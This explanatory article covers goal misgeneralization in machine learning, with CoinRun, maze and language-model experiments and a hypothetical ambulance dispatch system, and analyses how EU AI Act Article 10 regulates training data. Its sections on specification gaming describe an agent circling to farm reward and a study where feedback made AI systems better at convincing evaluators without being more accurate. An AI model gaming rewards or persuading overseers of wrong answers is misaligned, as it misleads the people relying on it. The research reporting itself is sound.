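# Representative training data rules and AI systems that learn the wrong goal

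## How can a system that works in training pursue the wrong goal in new conditions?

Goal misgeneralization happens when a machine learning system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues an unintended goal, even though the feedback in training was correct. The problem matters to lawmakers as well as engineers because some laws aim to make AI systems safe partly by regulating their data. The most prominent of these rules, Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, requires that the data used to build certain risky systems be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. One hope behind such rules is that a system built on good data will behave well in conditions it has not met. Whether it will depends on how a system can score well in training and still learn the wrong goal.

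### Training data and distribution shift

In machine learning, an algorithm sets the rules that a program follows, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes them. Developers start with a flexible mathematical function that has many adjustable numbers. They feed it examples, called training data, such as X-ray images labeled with the correct diagnosis, and an algorithm changes the numbers until the function's outputs score well. Most experiments on goal misgeneralization use reinforcement learning, in which the data come from trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. The algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

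The training distribution is the mix of situations in the training data, including how often each one occurs. Distribution shift is the difference between this mix and the one the system meets in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an imaginary system that answers questions about weather reports. In training, the temperatures average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5. The system then receives reports from a hotter country, where they average 20°C with a standard deviation of 4. A reading of 25°C can occur in either place, but if the temperatures follow the usual bell curve, readings above 25°C make up about one in 740 training reports and about one in ten from the hotter country. A habit that affects only the system's answers about these hot days could therefore hardly matter in training but matter often in use.

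Conditions may differ from training because the data never matched the world or because the world changed afterwards. A system can also change its conditions through its own actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that earned reward by chopping trees in a small simulated world where trees grow back more slowly the fewer remain. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down all the trees in most of its worlds, and it earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

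### Losing the skill and losing the aim

A system can fail under distribution shift by losing its capabilities, or by keeping them and pursuing the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes at random between episodes. It earns a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner that visited the spheres in the right order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its capabilities, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing sensible. When they instead replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent still navigated the obstacles well, but it followed the partner and collected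 penalties, even though it could observe the reward.

An agent that stood still or wandered would usually have scored 0 or 1, far better than the one that competently followed a bad guide. An incompetent system causes accidents, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a competent system with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Some of the literature therefore calls the first kind of failure benign and the second malign, though a "benign" failure can still be dangerous, as when a car loses the ability to steer.

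The best-known demonstration is Langosco and colleagues' experiment with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ends the episode. Software generates the levels, so an agent cannot rely on a memorised sequence of moves. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it at random spots that the agent could reach, the agent still moved through the level competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

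"Get to the right-hand end" had served as a proxy goal, a goal that calls for the same or nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in most or all training situations. The match was perfect in CoinRun, but it need not be. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as one whose optimal behaviour is similar to the intended goal's in most training situations and radically different in some new ones. Putting some of the training coins in random places makes the CoinRun failure rarer, which raises the question of how many such coins are enough.

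An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them. To test whether their agents were trying to reach the coin and missing it, both research groups compared them with an agent that could not see the coin. Langosco and colleagues' agent collected somewhat more coins than this baseline, which suggests that the coin still influenced it slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment over ten training runs, using a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, and found that the reward was nearly identical whether or not the coin was visible.

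In a further test, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran on through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". But the agent's critic, the component that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference to them. Two parts of the same system had thus learned different proxies for the intended goal, the coin.

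### What counts as a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent earns low reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimise a reward other than the intended one. To test whether a program appears to pursue a goal, they adapt a method from earlier work that distinguishes agents from devices. For a record τ of what the program did in one run, A(τ) is the probability of that record if the program were pursuing a goal, averaged over candidate goals. D(τ) is its probability if the program were only carrying out a fixed policy with no goal behind it, averaged over candidate policies. The program has misgeneralized its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and A(τ) exceeds D(τ) on average.

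Langosco and colleagues tried this test in a grid of squares small enough to calculate the probabilities exactly. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a program was an agent when it reliably walked to where the target used to be, the same as for a program that found the target wherever it was. It gave 0.07 for a program that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The test can therefore distinguish a program that has lost its skill from one that pursues the wrong goal, though few people would need it in a setting this simple. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful range of candidate goals is hard to specify.

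Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without restricting it to reinforcement learning. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch, would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

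Both definitions attribute goals to a system based on its behaviour. Shah and colleagues say that the model need not represent a goal internally or "desire" anything, and the comparison between A(τ) and D(τ) doesn't require this either. Both definitions also exclude systems that merely break down. They differ on whether the system must be able to do what its designers intended. Suppose someone moves the CoinRun coin to a high ledge that requires a kind of jump the agent never learned, and the agent runs to the end of the level as usual. Its reward is low and its behaviour is clearly goal-directed, so Langosco and colleagues' definition covers the case. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, since an agent with the right goal would not have reached the coin either. For questions about data, Shah and colleagues' narrower definition is arguably more useful, because it isolates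 the cases in which the system already has the skill and more practice at it would not help.

Friedl and colleagues have since stated a stricter version mathematically. Their agent behaves optimally for the training objective in the training conditions, but in new conditions it behaves optimally for some other objective and very badly for the training one. No real system is optimal in this sense, but they assume it so that they can prove theorems.

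All of this assumes that behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is orderly enough to be described as pursuing a goal, which is not obvious. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to walk to objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, and the training had not determined how an agent should choose between them. They then tested whether the choices fitted a simple model in which every object has one score and the higher score tends to win. With scores fitted to three quarters of the data, the model correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. At least in mazes, then, agents have something like stable preferences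 in situations that their training never covered.

### When the feedback itself is wrong

Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. The standard example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), is a boat-racing game called Coast Runners. In DeepMind's (2020) account, the aim was to finish the race as quickly as possible, but the agent also got reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and the best policy under that reward was to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Human feedback can also reward the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which calls this problem "goal misspecification", cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the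 systems more accurate.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization by the score under the training reward. The circling boat, which is gaming its specification, scores highly. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores nothing, and anyone who kept applying the training reward in the new levels would notice at once. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by the feedback, which is incorrect in specification gaming. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct but consistent with more than one goal.

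Outside games, it can be hard to tell whether a system learned the wrong goal from sound feedback or the feedback itself was at fault. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked about stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its tuning may have included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" was indistinguishable from the intended goal. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

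### How much the demonstrations prove

Most of the known cases are toy examples that researchers built to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues say that this is true of many of their own examples, and that these examples therefore reveal little about how likely the failure is in practice. Brown and Young describe their mazes as a deliberately controlled toy setting.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a small language model to answer in one of two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers on A questions only. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions under the two labels were identical. The model was still able to answer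 B questions, but training had selected the character that refuses them. Barzdukas and colleagues present such models as proof that these failures can occur, and don't expect them to closely resemble natural failures.

A few cases did arise without anyone designing them, including the sphere-following agent. Shah and colleagues also count an image classifier that was more likely to judge a skin lesion malignant when there was a ruler in the picture. However, Langosco and colleagues observe that in supervised learning, which includes classifiers like this one, it is difficult to tell a wrong goal from a missing skill. The evidence shows that the failure is possible and can appear without being designed, but nobody has a good estimate of how often it does.

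### A hypothetical dispatch system

A hypothetical case is closer than games and mazes to the systems that data laws address. An ambulance service builds a system that chooses a hospital for each emergency patient. The intended goal is to get the patient treated soonest. The service trains the system on records of past calls, each correctly labeled with the hospital that could have treated the patient soonest. In these records, that was almost always the nearest hospital. If the nearest hospital is 8 minutes away, the next is 20 minutes away, and both normally begin treatment 5 minutes after arrival, treatment starts after 13 minutes at the nearest and 25 at the next. In such calls, "send to the nearest" and "get treated soonest" lead to the same choice.

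One winter the nearest hospital is overwhelmed and patients there wait two hours. Reaching treatment now takes 128 minutes there, against 25 at the other hospital. This is a separating case, a situation in which the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behaviour. If the system responded to the surge by picking hospitals at random, that would be a capability failure. If it had learned from labels that named the hospital with the shortest drive, the fault would lie in the feedback. But if it reads the map correctly, allows for traffic and promptly takes each patient to the overwhelmed hospital, that is goal misgeneralization under both definitions, provided the system receives current waiting times and a little tuning would make it use them. If it receives no waiting times, Shah and colleagues would call the same behaviour a capability failure, while Langosco and colleagues'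 definition would still count it as goal misgeneralization.

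## What does Article 10 of the EU AI Act require of training data?

The hypothetical dispatch system would almost certainly fall under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, because the Act lists dispatching emergency services as a high-risk use. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Omnibus moved a paragraph of Article 10 on sensitive personal data into a new Article 4a and postponed the date when Article 10 starts to apply, but it did not change the criteria for good data.

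### Which systems the rule covers

Article 10 applies only to high-risk AI systems, so the makers of a film recommender have no duties under it. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring, law enforcement and migration, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Annex I lists EU product laws. AI covered by these laws is high-risk if it is both a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software and exam scoring as examples of sensitive uses, and robot-assisted surgery as an example of AI in a product.

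The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer. An ambulance service that built its own dispatch system would be both. A provider can sometimes take an Annex III system out of the high-risk category by showing that it poses no significant risk of harm, but must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

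Article 10 does not apply directly to some risky products. Section B of Annex I covers industries such as motor vehicles and civil aviation, where the EU plans to write matching requirements into each industry's own laws. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group, and the Commission must adapt the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. For products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where equivalent product rules can limit the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. It is therefore still uncertain how far Article 10 will apply to AI in products.

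### What providers have to do with their data

Article 10(1) covers validation and testing data as well as training data. Developers use validation data to choose between versions of the system and adjust its settings, and testing data to independently evaluate the finished system.

Paragraph 2 requires data governance and management practices that suit the system's intended purpose, and lists eight matters, (a) to (h), that they must cover. The first four concern how the provider obtains and understands its data. The ambulance service would have to account for its design choices (a) and the origin of its call records (b). Since the records contain personal data, it would also need to know why they were first collected, perhaps to monitor response times. It would have to manage the preparation of the data (c), including labelling, cleaning and updating. Labelling here means deciding, for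 each call, which hospital could have treated the patient soonest. The service would also have to formulate its assumptions about what the data measure and represent (d), for instance that the arrival time in a crew's log is when the patient entered the hospital.

The other four concern gaps and biases in the data. The service would have to assess whether the data sets it needs are available, large enough and suitable (e). It would have to examine them for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination (f), and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases (g). Point (f) applies especially to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. If a lender's system refuses loans to everyone from one district, the lender never learns which of them would have repaid, so its next training data contain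 no evidence that the refusals were mistaken. The service would also have to identify any gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance with the Act, and how to address them (h).

A provider could breach paragraph 2 even with excellent data, for example by buying it from a broker without finding out how the broker obtained it.

Under paragraph 6, a high-risk system developed without training an AI model has to meet these requirements only for its testing data. Suppose the ambulance service's programmers wrote the dispatch rule themselves, so that it adds the driving time to the current waiting time and chooses the lowest total. The service would have no training data, but the calls it used to test the rule would still have to be relevant and sufficiently representative.

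### The quality criteria and their qualifiers

Paragraph 3 of Article 10 requires data sets to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and "free of errors and complete" only "to the best extent possible". People often shorten this to a demand for error-free data. Even the summary above the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, an online copy of the provision, wrongly describes the data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors". The Commission notes that such summaries have no legal force.

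The difference matters for any large data set. Suppose the ambulance service has 200,000 past calls and 1% of them, or 2,000, name the wrong hospital because crews logged their times late. If the law required error-free data, even one of those records would breach it. Under the actual wording, the service complies if it has removed errors as far as possible. The Act does not define "possible", so it is unclear how far the cost of checking 200,000 records would excuse the errors that remain.

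On the most natural reading, "to the best extent possible" qualifies only "free of errors" and "complete". Representativeness has its own qualifier, "sufficiently", which sets a threshold. A provider that could obtain records from only one city would fall short if one city was not enough, even if it had done its best. But the Act gives no number or statistical test for "sufficiently", so a provider has to judge how many calls from small towns or winter surges its data should contain, and an authority may later disagree.

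Both judgments must be made "in view of the intended purpose", which is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. City records might be good enough for a system sold for use in cities, but inadequate if the provider also recommends it for mountain valleys. Article 10 does not require data on every situation that a system could encounter, so a provider can reduce the range of data it needs by narrowing the purpose it declares.

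Paragraph 3 also requires "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. If 25% of an area's emergency patients are over 75 but only 5% of the training records are for patients that age, the service would have to explain the mismatch. It could correct this by adding a second data set with more elderly patients, because the Act allows data sets to meet the criteria in combination.

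Under paragraph 4, the data must take into account, as far as the intended purpose requires, what is particular to the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. For the dispatch system, the geographical setting might include mountain roads that close in snow, and the behavioural setting might include how callers in the region describe their symptoms. The functional setting could include whether a human dispatcher confirms each choice or the system sends ambulances by itself. The Act does not define these terms, and they overlap. Like paragraph 3, paragraph 4 sets conditions on the data but not on what a system learns from them. Article 15 covers a system's accuracy and robustness separately.

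### How "free of errors" acquired its qualifiers

The common summary would have been accurate for the Commission's 2021 proposal, which required data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The sentence in the proposal did not include "sufficiently" or "best extent possible", or mention the intended purpose. Critics objected that nobody could comply. Liza's *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a June 2022 workshop paper, quotes Fiazza's complaint that "it is not presently known how to fulfill the bill". Fiazza gave the example of medical robots, whose makers would have to account for rare events, unusual anatomy and rare diseases. Ebers and colleagues, whom Liza also cites, considered the rule impossible to enforce in practice and feared that it would hamper innovation.

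The proposal required "a prior assessment" of the availability, quantity and suitability of the necessary data, and Liza objected to the quantity part. Developers choose the size of a data set by rules of thumb, such as some multiple of the number of categories the system distinguishes or of the adjustable numbers in the model, and Liza argues that no theory can determine the right size for a real system. If nobody can calculate how much data is enough, nobody can verify that a data set is complete. The requirement that data be "free of errors" is also hard to apply to systems that learn from huge quantities of text or images without human labels, because it is unclear what would count as an error.

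The adopted text almost entirely meets the objection about errors and completeness, since providers now have to make data error-free and complete only as far as possible. It does much less to meet the objection about quantity. The word "prior" was removed, but point (e) still requires an assessment of how much data the system needs. This seems defensible because, although Liza shows that developers cannot calculate the exact amount in advance, they can still make a reasoned estimate and revise it as they see how errors fall with more data. Liza also objects that the proposal did not specify how well a system should perform on unseen data, and the final Article 10 does not specify this either.

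Liza's paper covers the criticism but not the negotiations, so it cannot show how much these critics influenced the lawmakers. The lawmakers did, however, qualify the words that the critics had called unworkable.

### When Article 10 applies, and the penalties

Nobody has to comply with Article 10 yet. The Omnibus postponed its start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. In the Omnibus's recitals, the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and other guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities.

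A provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A dispatch system that entered service in November 2027 could remain outside Article 10 for years. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This deadline is better read as an end to the exemption for existing systems than as extra time for new ones, because it appears in the paragraph on systems already in use. The law firm Cooley instead presents it as a special deadline for public-sector systems in general.

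Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to draw up technical documentation showing that the system meets the requirements, and the system has to pass a conformity assessment. For Annex III uses other than biometrics, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so no outside body has to examine the training data before sale, and an authority might look at the data only after something goes wrong.

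A provider that breaches Article 10 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 99(4) sets this fine for breaches of several duties, including those of providers under Article 16. It doesn't name Article 10, but Article 16 requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems meet requirements such as Article 10. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* gives the same ceiling for breaches of the Act's transparency duties, which fall under the same paragraph. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-cap" firms, which have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, while a small firm with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €600,000.

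### When someone else trained the model

Article 10 regulates high-risk systems, and a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks, is not in itself such a system. Examples of these models are OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Their providers have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, but have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before then. According to Mondaq, they must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also assess and mitigate that risk. The documentation must describe the training data, including their origin and how the provider selected them, and the provider must publish a summary of their content. The Act does not require these data to be representative or as free of errors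 as possible.

A company that builds a high-risk system on such a model is the provider of that system, so Article 10 will apply to it. Suppose a software company takes another firm's language model, tunes it on 5,000 labeled job applications and sells it for sorting CVs. The 5,000 applications, and any data the company uses for validation and testing, clearly have to meet the criteria. It is less clear whether the enormous body of text the other firm used to train the model must meet them too. Paragraph 1 requires the system's data sets to meet the criteria "whenever such data sets are used", but does not specify by whom.

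If Article 10 covers the text that the underlying model was originally trained on, a software company that builds on the model is responsible for data it has never seen and cannot correct. If the article covers only the data the company itself uses, no quality criterion applies to most of the data the system learned from. A company that does no training and only writes instructions for the model might even argue that paragraph 6 limits its duties to testing data, but others could reply that its system still relies on a model that someone trained. The wording does not settle which reading is correct.

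Article 25, as amended, gives the company some help by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model within it to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. When someone turns an existing AI system, such as a general chatbot, into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing and validation, where relevant.

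Neither rule expressly gives the new provider a right to see the training data. The original provider can also avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Under the Omnibus, breaching these cooperation duties can lead to the same fines as breaching Article 10.

When one company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office supervises the system instead of national authorities, with exceptions for some sectors. The AI Office can impose fines and order periodic payments to force a company to cooperate or comply with its decisions.

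### Sensitive data for detecting bias

Article 10(2) requires providers to look for bias, which can require information that data protection law makes hard to use. To find out whether a system serves one ethnic group worse than another, a provider may need to know which people in its data belong to each. Ethnic origin, health and religion are among the "special categories" of personal data that EU law protects most strictly. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, studied the permission to use such data for this purpose when it was still paragraph 5 of Article 10 and covered only providers of high-risk systems.

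The new Article 4a keeps that permission and its conditions. The provider may process the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must secure the data, control who sees them, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed them. Cooley reports that the Commission proposed a looser test than strict necessity and that Parliament and the Council restored the original one.

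Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that it does not oblige these groups to look for bias. Article 10(2)(f) and (g) will still require providers of high-risk systems to do so, and Article 4a already applies so that they can start before those duties bind them. The permission is limited to bias, so a provider that wanted patients' medical records only to cover more rare situations would need another legal basis.

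### Standards and guidelines

The Act does not specify how representative data must be to count as "sufficiently representative", so much of the phrase's practical meaning will come from technical standards. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard, systems that follow it have a legal presumption of conformity, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains.

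CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026. One standard, on the quality management systems of companies that provide AI, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still under development. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers their providers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not bring the same legal presumption.

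Two of the unfinished standards, prEN 18284 on data and prEN 18283 on bias, matter most for Article 10. DIN, the German standards body, says on its *Artificial Intelligence* project page that prEN 18284 is meant to define metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness for any kind of AI. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also lists prEN 18283 as under development.

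The most detailed public account of both drafts is *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), written in June 2025 by the head of the responsible working group. The data draft followed a data set from planning through collection, labelling and release to retirement. It also covered the use of data sets in AI, especially the "semantic independence" of testing data, which presumably means that testing data should not repeat the training data in another form. The bias draft covered how to assess and reduce bias in data sets, and Davenport was still asking for help with measures of bias. His group was not trying to standardise the permission to use sensitive data, which is not a requirement, and he doubted that anyone could standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

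In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. Normally a draft goes out for public comment, called an enquiry, and then to a formal vote. Under the decision, a draft skips the vote if the outcome of its enquiry is positive, and the drafters deal with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The first edition of a standard approved this way may therefore contain problems that commenters had already pointed out.

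The Commission's own guidelines are at an earlier stage. On 19 May 2026 it published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, more than three months after they were due. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft covers only classification and that guidance on compliance will follow. The Commission took comments until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25, which could clarify the quality criteria and the position of companies that build on other firms' models. The Omnibus sets no deadline for these guidelines, though it sets one of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on the overlap with product law.

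## Why do regulators expect representative data to prevent failures in new conditions?

The reasoning behind Article 10 of the AI Act appears in the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a consultation paper published the year before the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission argued that the behaviour of many AI systems depends heavily on their training data, so data rules could make the systems safer and fairer. For high-risk applications, it suggested separate data requirements for safety, discrimination and privacy.

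### Broad data for safety, representative data for fairness

To make products safe, developers would have to train systems on data that are "sufficiently broad" and "cover all relevant scenarios needed to avoid dangerous situations". To prevent unlawful discrimination, they would have to use data sets that are "sufficiently representative", especially by gender and ethnicity.

Representative data is not always broad. Suppose a river floods an ambulance service's main bridge about once every ten years. Five years of call records would more likely than not include no flood, yet they could be a faithful sample of the service's ordinary work. To cover floods, the service would need records from another region or a simulation. Adding many of them would make floods look more common than they are, so the data would be broader but less representative in that respect.

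The adopted Article 10 includes the phrase "sufficiently representative" but not the phrase about dangerous scenarios. The representativeness requirement therefore has to cover those scenarios too, with some help from the weaker duty to make data as complete as possible.

The European Commission did not expect good data to be enough. The White Paper also proposed requirements for robustness, accuracy and human oversight. Developers would have had to document how they built a system, and a footnote gives "what the model shall optimise for" as an example of what to record.

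In its consultation response, *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, the Scottish Government agreed that training data are fundamental but doubted that anyone could show that a data set covers every dangerous scenario, because people usually discover such scenarios after the event. It also argued that apparent diversity in the data does not guarantee that a neural network will be fit for purpose, so regulators would also have to examine training and testing methods.

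Recital 67 of the EU AI Act gives the official justification for Article 10. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they impose no duties. According to Recital 67, high-quality data plays a "vital role" in the performance of many AI systems. The aim is that a high-risk system "performs as intended and safely" and does not become a source of unlawful discrimination. The White Paper had separated these aims, but Recital 67 puts them in one sentence.

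The recital explains in some detail how bad data lead to discrimination. Historical data can contain bias, and the bias can grow when a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The recital gives no comparable explanation of how good data make a system perform as intended, and it does not mention conditions that the system has never met. Its implicit argument seems to be that if the data reflect the setting where people will use the system, fewer of the conditions it meets there will be new to it.

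### The same expectation for medical devices

Medical device regulators have adopted a similar approach. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators harmonise their rules, published ten guiding principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). They are practically identical to principles that the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada issued in 2021 (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025, *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*).

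Under Principle 3, developers should make sure that their data sufficiently represent the intended patients, the environment where people will use the device, and the measurements it will receive. Relevant patient characteristics include age, sex, race, location and medical condition. The sample should be large enough that results "can be reasonably generalized to the intended population of interest". Opinion polls rely on the same reasoning when they use a good sample to draw conclusions about people who were not surveyed.

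The principle serves both safety and fairness. IMDRF expects representative data to help developers manage bias, make the device work across the whole intended population and find groups for which it works less well. Unlike Article 10, the principle also covers the data developers use to monitor a device after release. Other principles call for test data that are independent of the training data, including by coming from different hospitals, and for tests that consider "potential confounding factors", which are features that occur alongside a disease in the data but are not signs of it.

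IMDRF presents the principles as a call to action to standards organisations and regulators, and they do not bind manufacturers. Its later draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), builds on them. IMDRF also warns that devices based on generative AI may use models whose origins the device maker does not control. Article 10 does not resolve the same difficulty for companies that build on other firms' models.

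### Failures that better coverage prevents

The regulators' argument is strongest when the data contain too few examples of a group or condition, or none at all. Training usually reduces the average error over all the examples, so mistakes on rare cases have little effect on it. Suppose 1% of the ambulance service's training calls come from mountain villages and the system gets every one of them wrong. If it gets everything else right, it still scores 99%, and training does little to correct the mistakes. If village calls made up 20% of the data, the same mistakes would reduce the score to 80%, and training would do much more to correct them. If there were no village calls, training would not penalise mistakes there at all, and the system's choices would depend on how it happened to extrapolate from the towns.

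Better coverage also protects against a change in how often situations occur, if the right answer in each situation stays the same. Researchers call this kind of change covariate shift. Let p(x) be the share of cases in use that are of type x, and e(x) the system's error rate on that type. The overall error rate is the sum of p(x) × e(x) over all types. A change in the mix of cases changes p(x) but not e(x). If training covered every type well enough to make every e(x) small, the overall error rate stays small whatever the new mix is.

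Suppose 2% of the dispatch system's training calls came on snowy days, and it chooses the wrong hospital in 30% of those calls but only 2% of the others. Its overall error rate on the training mix is about 2.6%. In a harsh winter, when 40% of calls come on snowy days, the overall rate rises to 13.2%, although the system has not changed. If the service adds enough snowy-day calls to the training data to reduce the error rate on such calls to 4%, the overall rate in the same winter is 2.8%.

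The calculation fails if the right answer changes, for instance because a hospital closes its trauma unit. A system trained on the old records would then learn the wrong answer, however well they covered the region, and the service would need new records.

Data coverage is also one of the easiest properties of a machine learning system to check before the system goes on sale. An inspector can count the village calls in a data set without understanding how the model works, and the provider knows how to correct a shortage.

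### Evidence from roads and hospitals

Recent studies of driving broadly support the argument. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tests vision-based driving models in conditions that differ from their training data in region, season and other respects. Accuracy in one urban condition outside the training data rose from 60.6% to 70.1% when training covered two sets of conditions instead of one. Broader training slightly reduced accuracy elsewhere, from 100% to 98.3% in the original training conditions and from 99.3% to 96.5% in one shifted condition that the model already handled well. The paper attributes such losses to the model's finite capacity, since it has to fit several kinds of conditions at once. It also finds that deliberately training on difficult conditions can partly substitute for more data.

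Another experiment, in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026), varied the diversity of the training data while keeping the amount fixed. It used driving world models, which learn to predict how a traffic scene will develop. One model was trained on 63,000 scenes from the nuPlan data set, and another on the same number of scenes drawn from both nuPlan and a second data set, Argoverse 2. On unseen Argoverse 2 scenes, the model trained on both data sets had a lower average "surprise", a score where lower is better.

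The mixed training data included Argoverse 2 scenes, so the experiment shows the benefit of filling a known gap. It does not test driving in a place that neither data set covers. The mixed model also scored better than one trained on 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenes alone (0.228 against 0.264, where lower is better). But training on Argoverse 2 alone became unstable after about 30 passes through the data, which weakens this evidence for variety.

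In medicine, the problem is often that a system works in the hospital where its developers built it but does worse in others. In *Generalizable machine learning models for rapid antimicrobial resistance prediction*, Duroux, Meyer and colleagues (2026) worked on software that uses a laboratory measurement of a microbe to predict which drugs it will resist. They used 54,283 such measurements from four Swiss laboratories. Earlier models of this kind lost accuracy in hospitals and years outside their training data, and Duroux and colleagues list plausible reasons, including differences in patients, microbes and ways of collecting samples. They changed how the model represents microbes and drugs, which improved performance across hospitals by 10% on a measure that combines how many resistant cases a model finds with how often its warnings are right. Broader data are therefore not the only remedy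 for this kind of failure.

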